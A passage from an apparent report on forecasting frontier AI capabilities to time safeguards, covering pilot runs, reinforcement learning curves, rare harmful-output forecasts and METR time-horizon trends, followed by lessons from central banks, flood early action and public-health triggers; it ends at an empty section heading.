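Repeating a full training run of a large language model dozens of times would be too expensive. The researchers instead took small Qwen2.5 models, randomised the final layers and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers, and the rest reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter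 models scored roughly 25 per cent or higher.

This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because much of the difference was in whether a model had learned to answer in the right format, and the runs shared most of their original training. It also suggests that luck matters less once a model is large enough, which is reassuring about the main run but not about the pilots. If 30 per cent of runs at a pilot's size gain an ability, a single pilot has a 70 per cent chance of missing it, and a developer would need nine pilots for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That may be practical for very small pilots, but if each used 3 per cent of the main run's compute, nine would use more than a quarter as much compute as the main run.

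If the developer trained models with several random seeds at each size, it could forecast the share of runs that will succeed instead of a single score. This would suit a forecast trigger well, because a share that rises from 5 to 15 to 40 per cent across three sizes gives the developer a reason to prepare, even though any single run may still not show the ability.

### What pilot runs can forecast, bound or miss

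The evidence supports forecasts for some abilities, upper limits for others, and very little for the rest. Which applies depends on both the ability and the test the developer has.

| What a developer can do | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the result | Pilots already succeed at a measurable rate, and the method has worked in backtests on similar tasks | Writing short functions; answering general knowledge questions |
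| Put a ceiling on the success rate | Pilots fail, but the developer can check thousands of tries automatically | Exploiting a flaw in a simulated computer system |
| Learn almost nothing | Pilots fail and each try is expensive, or the ability comes from training that the pilots leave out | Guiding a novice through laboratory work; long tasks for agents |

For an ability in the first row, the developer can estimate the probability of a crossing from the size of its past prediction errors. It should use errors on the same kind of task, since a ladder that was within one point on MMLU was off by eleven points on ARC-Challenge. It also needs to run several pilots that differ enough in loss, and to use the same training data in the pilots and the main run.

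A ceiling is more useful for a rule like the one in METR's template, which lets a developer scale up only after arguing that the next model will stay below the threshold. If 100,000 failures and a cautious growth rate put the large model's success rate far below the dangerous level, the developer has a reasonable argument for scaling up. The developer would also have to allow for faster growth than the formula predicts, and run more than one seed.

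The last row probably contains many of the abilities that developers worry about most. If an expert has to judge each attempt and there is money for only ten, ten failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26 per cent in the pilot, before any extrapolation. A developer should not treat a zero in such a test as a low forecast or use it to postpone a safeguard. Breaking the task into parts that a computer can check can sometimes help, though the pilots may succeed at every part and still fail to put them together.

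## Predicting trained agents: reinforcement learning, rare behaviour and trends across releases

Pre-training pilots can't show what reinforcement learning will add to a model, and developers are using more compute for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of the compute it used for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

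A developer can still try to forecast what such training will produce by extending the run's learning curve or the trend across earlier releases. Once the model exists, a small test can help predict how often it will give rare harmful answers in wide use.

### Extending a reinforcement learning curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back. They found that the pass rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve as compute $C$ increased:

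$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

In their largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to an 8-billion-parameter model's results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, and the run levelled off near 65. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent from the same data. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, and the researchers adopted 2 points as their margin of error.

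The forecast was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values ($C_{\text{mid}} \approx 10{,}900$ and $B = 1.7$), the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 per cent by 100,000. That left at most 3 percentage points of improvement to predict, hardly more than the margin of error. A second test, on a larger model, was somewhat harder because the researchers fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, which left up to 6 points to predict.

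Forecasts like these give little warning. A typical run in the study used 80 GPUs, which would take 26 days to complete the last 50,000 GPU-hours, enough time at most to update a misuse filter.

The curve also holds for only one training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. In another, letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 per cent but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, the model with short answers had made 79 per cent of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the one with long answers had made only 18 per cent. A developer comparing their scores at that point would have wrongly expected the short-answer model to end up stronger. Some recipes broke down, including one based on DeepSeek's that became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. As with pilot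 runs, developers therefore need to fit a new curve when they change the recipe.

### Abilities outside the training problems

Khatri and colleagues took their test problems from the same collection as the training problems. But a dangerous ability may be a side effect of training on something else. For example, training on ordinary programming tasks could make a model better at hacking.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the curves also work on other kinds of tasks. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable on mathematics benchmarks but less so on programming and planning, which are closer to what a hacking agent does.

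They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. At step 200, a developer would therefore have had little basis for choosing between a forecast with a ceiling and one without.

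Developers might also be able to estimate an upper limit on a model's performance before reinforcement learning begins. Some researchers suspect that this training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. If so, a developer could give the pre-trained model a thousand tries at each problem and treat the share it solves as the limit. Cheng and colleagues often found results that fit this view, especially in mathematics, where training raised the success rate on a single try but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries.

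On the BoxNet puzzle, however, training raised the share solved within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 per cent, so the supposed limit would have been too low. The pre-trained model rarely solved BoxNet on a single try, and pre-trained models will probably also rarely succeed on a single try at the dangerous tasks for which a developer most wants a limit.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

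A finished model can look safe in testing and still do harm once millions of people use it. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries will almost certainly produce none, but a million queries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. For queries with different probabilities $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, and a few of the most dangerous queries often account for much of it.

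Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. They first estimate the probability $p$ that the model answers each test query harmfully, even if it usually refuses. They can do this by sampling many answers, or by reading off the probability the model gives to one particular harmful sentence. They then convert each probability into a score,

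$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and keep the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect these scores to follow a straight line. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the ten scores. The researchers extend the line to a larger $n$ and convert the score back into a probability.

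Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01 per cent ($10^{-4}$) chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent ($10^{-2}$) chance. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the line predicts a 10 per cent ($10^{-1}$) chance for the worst query in 10,000 and about 32 per cent ($10^{-0.5}$) for the worst in 100,000. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, could easily have seen no harmful answer.

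Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the result for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, but some very large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing the key information, the method was right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

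An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the forecast is one in a billion, but not when the forecast is 5 per cent and the cutoff is 10 per cent. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when something fails. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

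The method needs a finished model, as does OpenAI's replay of earlier conversations, so it is more useful for a gradual release than for planning before training. A developer could open a model to a small group, forecast the worst query for a group a hundred times larger, and, if the forecast exceeds the cutoff, strengthen the model's filters before expanding access. OpenAI's replay, by contrast, finds only behaviour common enough to occur in its sample.

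### Predicting how much a model helps people

A harmful answer is more dangerous if it helps someone do something they otherwise could not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's uplift $U$ as people's performance with the model divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants, which can take months, while developers release new versions much faster.

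They therefore propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores by regression:

$$U \approx \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n.$$

Each $BM$ is a score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from older models tested in human trials. The formula would give a quick estimate of uplift for a minor new version. The developer would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a fixed level. A high forecast would thus trigger a better measurement, which is less burdensome than a safeguard.

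This is still a proposal, and there may be too little data for it. Vaccaro and colleagues say existing uplift studies are scarce, small and hard to compare. With trials on six models and scores on six benchmarks, the formula could usually match all the past results exactly and still be useless for predicting the result for a seventh model. It also fails in the most alarming case, when people can't do the task at all without the model, because $U$ is then infinite and a regression cannot include an infinite value. The researchers treat such a result as a separate warning that deserves the closest scrutiny.

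The trials also have to use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of an acceptable standard, that performance on a safe task should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in performance on similar tasks. At exactly 25 per cent, the typical prediction error would be only about 13 per cent smaller than from always guessing the average. Predictions from a regression trained on such trials would include this error as well as the regression's own.

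### Crossing dates and doubling times

For safeguards that take years, developers have to extend a trend across releases. METR's time horizon is convenient for this because it has grown roughly exponentially. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon is $H_0$ at date $t_0$ and doubles every $T$ days, it reaches a threshold $H^*$ at

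$$t^* = t_0 + T\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A threshold of 40 hours, a normal working week, is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings away.

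METR's doubling time depends strongly on which years it includes, and the forecast changes with it.

| Releases included | Doubling time | Forecast for 16 hours | Forecast for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2026 | August 2026 |

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Even the fastest trend had therefore predicted this horizon slightly too late, and the slowest was about half a year late. If a developer needed nine months to prepare a safeguard for a 40-hour horizon, it could wait until September 2026 to start if it believed the slowest trend, but would already be too late at the beginning of 2026 if it believed the fastest. The difference between the trends also gives a developer room to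 choose a convenient window.

An error in the starting level affects the forecast less. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Lowering the starting level by 20 per cent delays the forecast crossing by about one month at the fastest doubling time and two months at the slowest.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A trigger that relied on measuring 40 hours could not work until somebody built a longer test, so for now a forecast would be the only way to act on that threshold. METR made a six-month projection in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

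### Which curve to extend

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which the table gives good reason to doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions up to six months ahead, then added the next model to the data and repeated.

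It did this for four measures of progress. On three of them (METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's own index of general capability, and an index of mathematics scores), a single straight line fitted the data less well than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves with steadily increasing growth fitted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded it could not determine a precise rate.

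The winning fit describes a break linked to reasoning models, so it would have been little help to a forecaster in early 2024, before any had come out. Forecasters can now include that break, but the next one may have a different cause.

The acceleration may not extend to every dangerous ability either. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. On the fourth, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A developer forecasting laboratory skills therefore can't simply use the doubling time for software.

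### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts about agents for January 2026. To choose a method, they backtested six candidates on 38 existing models. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

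| Step in between | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

These typical errors are based on few data points because they cover only the best models of their time. Release date with PC-1 did best, but the researchers used release date with Elo for their agent forecasts because almost all leading models had Elo ratings.

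Pimpale and colleagues applied the forecasting method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent's score depends heavily on elicitation. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62 per cent. They therefore made two forecasts of the share that agents would solve in January 2026: 54 per cent with simple tools and 87 per cent with the best elicitation.

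The higher forecast was fairly close. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about 6 points below the forecast and within the method's typical error. The benchmark may explain part of the gap, because the researchers assumed that scores could reach 100 per cent. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The problems with these faulty tests make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the expected solutions might struggle to score far above 84 per cent.

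The forecast for simple tools was much too low. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line and a file editor, although the model could reason at great length. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out this kind of extra computation and might be too conservative. Forecasting too low is the worrying error for a trigger, because a developer that set a threshold at 70 per cent and relied on the simple-tools forecast would not have expected models to cross it by January 2026, when they had in fact done so months earlier.

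### When a model leaves the trend

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, first estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete doubled every 8 months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two newer models exceeded both trends.

For a threshold three doublings away, the revision moves the expected crossing from 24 months ahead to about 14. A company with an 18-month security project would have expected to finish six months before the crossing, but under the revised trend it would finish about four months after. A commitment that relies on a trend therefore needs regular updates and some margin for the next revision.

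Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell a lasting acceleration from a single exceptional model. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch's index. Shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Opus 4.7, and in that model's system card it fitted a line through eight earlier models with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

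Anthropic also estimated that progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one release later, with Opus 4.6. Because the estimate depends so much on which release is chosen as the start, it is a poor basis for predicting the next model.

Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the old trend line, within the range of earlier errors. That suggests Mythos Preview was an exception, perhaps because Anthropic got a one-off gain from training a larger model. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's best models had returned to the old trend. The scale is also open to dispute, because it includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the scores to Epoch's public scale and found a smaller jump, though the accuracy of his conversion is in doubt.

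Later data from the whole field suggest that the pace did not change much. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that its index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had found in data up to December 2025. However, a single exceptional model can still arrive before safeguards are ready. A developer that timed its security for the date when the old trend line reached Mythos Preview's level would have been five months late, even if the line was right.

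### How wide the interval should be

A forecast for one model has to allow for both uncertainty in the trend and the chance that the model departs from it. At METR's middle doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of a model six months from now would be roughly 1.4 doublings above today's level, and that of a model twelve months from now roughly 2.8.

The range of doubling times, from 89 to 196 days, adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.6 doublings either way after six months and 1.1 after twelve. Mythos Preview is a reasonable guide to how far an individual model may depart from the trend. Its departure of five months, or 1.2 doublings at the middle rate, was the largest among about nine models on Anthropic's trend, so a typical 90% interval should extend about that far. If the two errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.3 doublings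 after six months and 1.6 after twelve.

| Time ahead | Central forecast | Interval | Starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 times today's horizon | 1 to 7 times | 5 to 35 hours |
| 12 months | 7 times today's horizon | 2 to 21 times | 10 to 105 hours |

The interval would have covered the progress METR measured starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. GPT-5 reached about 3.6 hours within six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours within a year. This is only weak support for the interval, because the doubling times were partly based on the same models. The interval also leaves out testing errors, and a new training method could break the trend again, so a cautious developer should widen it.

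A forecast with a wide interval can still be enough to trigger a safeguard. If the forecast starts from Opus 4.5 and errors in the number of doublings follow a bell curve, a model released six months later has about a 3 per cent chance of crossing the 40-hour threshold, and one released twelve months later has about a 45 per cent chance. The chance reaches 10 per cent after about eight months, so a developer with a 10 per cent cutoff would need its safeguard ready more than four months before the central forecast of December 2026. If the safeguard took nine months to build, work should have begun a month before Opus 4.5 came out.

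## How central banks, disaster agencies and health authorities act on forecasts

Central banks have set interest rates based on forecasts for decades. More recently, aid agencies have started paying people before a predicted flood arrives, and health authorities have ordered vaccines against an epidemic that had barely begun. All of them have had to decide how far to trust a forecast and how firmly to commit to acting on it, and some of the results are well documented.

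### Interest rates and delayed effects

A central bank that targets inflation, usually at 2 per cent a year, controls it mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which eventually slows price rises, but the full effect can take two years. Svensson therefore concluded in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* that the bank should set rates based on its own forecast of inflation at the time the decision will take effect.

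A model with two equations shows why:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + 0.5\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.6\,y_t - r_t.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation in year $t$ and $y_t$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy produces more than it can sustain. The bank chooses $r_t$, the inflation-adjusted interest rate minus its neutral level. A change in $r$ affects output after one year and inflation after two.

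Suppose inflation is 2 per cent and the output gap is 1 per cent. If the bank leaves $r$ at zero, inflation will be 2.5 per cent next year and 2.8 per cent the year after. The bank can no longer prevent the 2.5, but it can bring inflation back to 2 per cent in the second year by setting $r$ to 1.6 now, while inflation is still on target. If it waits until it observes 2.5 per cent, it can't prevent the 2.8 either. Getting back to 2 per cent in the third year then takes a deeper slump, with output 1.6 per cent below its sustainable level instead of 1 per cent.

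This is close to a forecast trigger, except that a bank can adjust its rate in small steps and reverse them later, so it doesn't need a probability cutoff. Public scrutiny is the main limit on its discretion. Svensson argued that targeting the forecast makes a central bank easier to monitor, since outsiders can compare a published forecast with the target without waiting two years for the result.

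A stricter approach is to tie the interest rate to a formula. The best known is the rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,y.$$

The formula leaves no room for convenient judgement about the interest rate $i$, but it relies on an estimate of the output gap, and statisticians keep revising the data behind that estimate. If the first estimate is −4 per cent and the revised one is zero, the rule will have recommended a rate 2 points too low. Orphanides (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that the rule's recommendations differed considerably between the original and the revised data, and that they were still changing substantially a year later.

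*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) applies the Taylor rule to the figures that US officials had in the 1970s, a decade of high inflation. Following the rule would have led to interest rates similar to the ones they chose, so a binding promise to follow it would hardly have helped. An AI developer that ties a safeguard to a formula has a similar problem if better elicitation later shows that the scores it used were too low. A backtest of the formula should use the scores that were available at the time, because corrected scores would make the method look better than it was.

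### The Federal Reserve waits for results

In 2020, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) moved away from acting on forecasts. Inflation had been below target for years, and one of its vice chairs argued that low unemployment had become a poor guide to future inflation. That September, the Fed's rate-setting committee said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until three conditions held, only the last of which involved a forecast. Employment had to reach its maximum level, inflation had to reach 2 per cent, and inflation had to be on track to exceed 2 per cent moderately for some time.

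Some members saw this as an advantage and, according to the April 2021 minutes, emphasised that policy would follow "observed progress" and "not … uncertain economic forecasts". A couple of others worried that inflation might build up before it was obvious enough for the committee to react.

Inflation passed 2 per cent in March 2021 and reached 5 per cent by October. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 6.8 per cent that June. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, examined the minutes, statements and speeches of the Fed's rate-setting committee to find out why it waited. They consider December 2021 the clearest case. By then, the committee agreed that both inflation conditions for raising the rate had been more than met, and most members thought employment could reach its maximum relatively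 soon. The committee still kept the rate near zero until employment reached that level, even though a rise in December would have taken longer to affect the economy than employment was expected to take to reach its maximum.

A better forecast would have helped too. In June 2021, the median committee member expected inflation of 3.4 per cent that year and just over 2 per cent in 2022. A committee that acted on those forecasts might not have raised rates much in the summer. In August, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, argued for waiting because the main effects of responding to a temporary rise in inflation would arrive after the need had passed and would put people out of work. Romer and Romer accept that the belief in temporary inflation contributed to the delay. But by September, members were predicting both above-target inflation and very low unemployment, and nobody proposed raising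 rates before late 2022.

Economists disagree about which part of the 2020 policy did the damage. Romer and Romer blame the ambitious employment condition and, to a lesser extent, the reluctance to act on forecasts. The policy also called for a period of above-target inflation to make up for earlier shortfalls, but they think this mattered little because inflation rose so fast that the average was soon above 2 per cent. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) gives this make-up policy a major role. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) found that the Fed reacted to average inflation after 2020 rather than to current inflation, which delays the response when demand surges. The lobby group Employ America (2025), which defends the Fed's emphasis on employment, responded to the Fed's later revision of the policy by crediting part of the 2020 version with helping the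 economy recover quickly from that year's recession.

If Romer and Romer are right, much of the harm came from the Fed's promise to wait until all three conditions were met, because one unmet condition was enough to stop the committee from acting on the other two. A developer would have the same problem if it promised to start a safeguard only when a forecast was high and a test result was also worrying.

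The promise had an escape clause that let the committee change course if risks emerged that threatened its goals, but the committee never used it. Romer and Romer think explicit promises generally make a central bank slower to respond to news. They also cite the Fed's quarter-point increases at seventeen consecutive meetings between 2004 and 2006, after it had signalled a measured pace. Exactly the same increase is unlikely to have been right every time.

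They accept that acting on forecasts will lead to some mistakes, but expect more from acting on current conditions, which will have changed by the time policy takes effect. Their remedy for bad forecasts is to improve them. The Fed has since moved some way in this direction. In August 2025 it dropped the make-up policy, and, according to investingLive's *A summary by topic of the speech from Fed chair Powell*, it kept open the option of acting pre-emptively if a tight labour market threatens inflation. In June 2026, under a new chair, Kevin Warsh, it removed all its guidance about future rates.

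The Bank of England bases its decisions largely on a published inflation forecast, but it did not do much better than the Fed. It raised rates only three months earlier, and British inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, partly because of energy prices. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. His 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, though other forecasters had made similar errors. He also criticised its outdated software and the shortcomings of its main model. He recommended that staff routinely study their past errors and that the Bank publish alternative scenarios to show how policy might respond if the central forecast proved wrong. A developer with a forecast trigger could use scenarios in the same way, specifying in advance what it will do if progress is twice as fast as expected.

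### Paying households before a flood

Disaster agencies bind themselves to act on forecasts more than central banks do. A national Red Cross or Red Crescent society can write an early action protocol, which specifies a forecast level, the actions that follow and the people they should reach. If the international federation approves the protocol, the federation sets money aside and releases it when the forecast reaches that level, so nobody has to appeal to donors once the disaster is under way.

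The best-studied case of this approach is a United Nations pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. According to Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*, the World Food Programme (WFP) had been developing the method with the Bangladesh Red Crescent and the government since 2015. A UN emergency fund had agreed to provide the money, and the pilot had two triggers.

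| Date in July 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The readiness trigger starts preparations, including calls to check who can receive money |
| 11 | The action trigger commits WFP to paying |
| 14 | More than half of the households receive their payment |
| 15, 16 and 18 | Further payments |
| 17 | Predicted flood peak at the central measuring station |
| 30 | Last payments |

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes both triggers. The first required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would exceed a level expected once in five years, for three days in a row. The second used a lead time of five days and a water level of 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

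A readiness cutoff of 50 per cent seems high for such a cheap step, since the cost-loss rule would favour starting phone calls at a much lower probability. One possible reason is that a false start also uses up staff time and goodwill. But the calls were worth making early because WFP had 40,000 households to contact. It reached about 38,000 and paid 23,434 of them. Each received 4,500 taka, or about 53 dollars, enough for roughly two weeks of food. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

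Pople and colleagues surveyed about 9,000 households ten to twelve weeks after the payments to measure their effect. WFP had hired only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so households that were on the same lists but had no working bKash account got nothing and became the comparison group.

| Outcome | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
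| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood, so it depends on people's memories. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in the households that had been paid were eating better.

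This was not a randomised trial. The two groups were similar on most measures the researchers could check, but paid households had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or savings before the flood. About 12 per cent of the comparison group also said they had received a WFP payment.

The bigger limitation is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood rather than just after it. The extra preparations suggest that timing mattered, since households have to move livestock to safety before the flood arrives. Among households paid on 14 July, those that got the money longer before their local peak did slightly better on two outcomes, but neither result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues,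 2024), a draft of the study, presented acting a day earlier as beneficial, but the published paper calls this result exploratory.

The Bangladesh pilot is good evidence that an organisation can act quickly on a forecast if it has made the decision and secured the money beforehand. The Center for Global Development attributes the speed to this arrangement, which removes the time that agencies normally spend proving a need and raising funds. An AI developer could likewise approve a safeguard's budget when it adopts the trigger, so that work can start when the forecast is high, without a further decision about funding.

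### What false alarms do to later warnings

If the Jamuna had not flooded, poor families would still have received enough money for two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues note that such payments do some good even without a flood, which makes false alarms easier to accept. They add that river forecasts in Bangladesh are unusually accurate, and that when forecasts are less accurate, paying early is less clearly better than paying quickly after a flood.

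In the United States, roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings have been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998) found much less of a problem with hurricanes. In 1996, officials told coastal residents of South Carolina to leave before two hurricanes that then landed further north. The unnecessary evacuations had little effect on residents' later decisions to leave.

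One explanation is that tornado warnings come often and give people only minutes, so they may stop paying attention, whereas people can follow a hurricane on the news for days and see that it only just missed them. If so, a developer could limit the damage from a false alarm by publishing the evidence behind it and showing how close the model came to the threshold. But these studies are about members of the public, who are free to ignore a warning. Engineers have less freedom to ignore one once their company has approved the budget for a safeguard, so false alarms may do less harm to later compliance.

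### Austin's hospital admissions and the vaccine of 1976

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Austin, Texas, used five stages of increasingly strict precautions. The city moved between stages mainly according to the average number of COVID-19 patients admitted to local hospitals each day. Researchers at the University of Texas simulated many possible epidemics and chose thresholds that would very probably keep intensive care from running out of beds, with as little time as possible under the strictest measures.

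Each stage was triggered by observed hospital admissions, but the forecast set the threshold. The researchers used admissions because they rise before intensive care fills up. If hospitals can cope with 100 admissions a day and restrictions take three weeks to slow admissions, restrictions need to begin at $100/2^{1.5}$, or about 35 a day, when admissions double every two weeks, and at about 12 when they double every week. Like a developer's safety buffer, the margin is only as reliable as the growth rate used to set it.

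In the researchers' simulations, several other plausible rules either acted too late or kept restrictions in place longer than necessary, but the simulations assumed that people would comply. A trigger is also of little use if the people who run it lack the authority to carry out the action, and the city lost some of that authority. By the summer of 2021, the state governor had barred local governments from requiring masks, so reaching the highest stage mostly produced advice.

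Early in 1976, a new influenza virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that experts associated with the pandemic of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population, and Congress provided 135 million dollars. Vaccination began in October. By mid-December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but the virus had not spread beyond the base. The government then suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

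The absence of an epidemic does not by itself show that the decision was wrong. Vaccine takes months to make, and even a fairly small chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 could justify having it ready. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the government asked to review the affair, criticised how officials made the decision. The officials had not agreed on how likely an epidemic was, and they approved making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision. One of their scientific advisers, Russell Alexander, had suggested stockpiling the vaccine and asked what evidence would justify using it. If officials had settled on an answer, the government could have kept the vaccine in storage through the autumn and avoided most of the harm.

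In Bangladesh, the readiness trigger started preparations a week before the action trigger released the money, and the process could have stopped before that release. In the 1976 US swine flu programme, the second step, vaccination, had no trigger of its own. A misuse filter needs a separate trigger for switching it on for ordinary users.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

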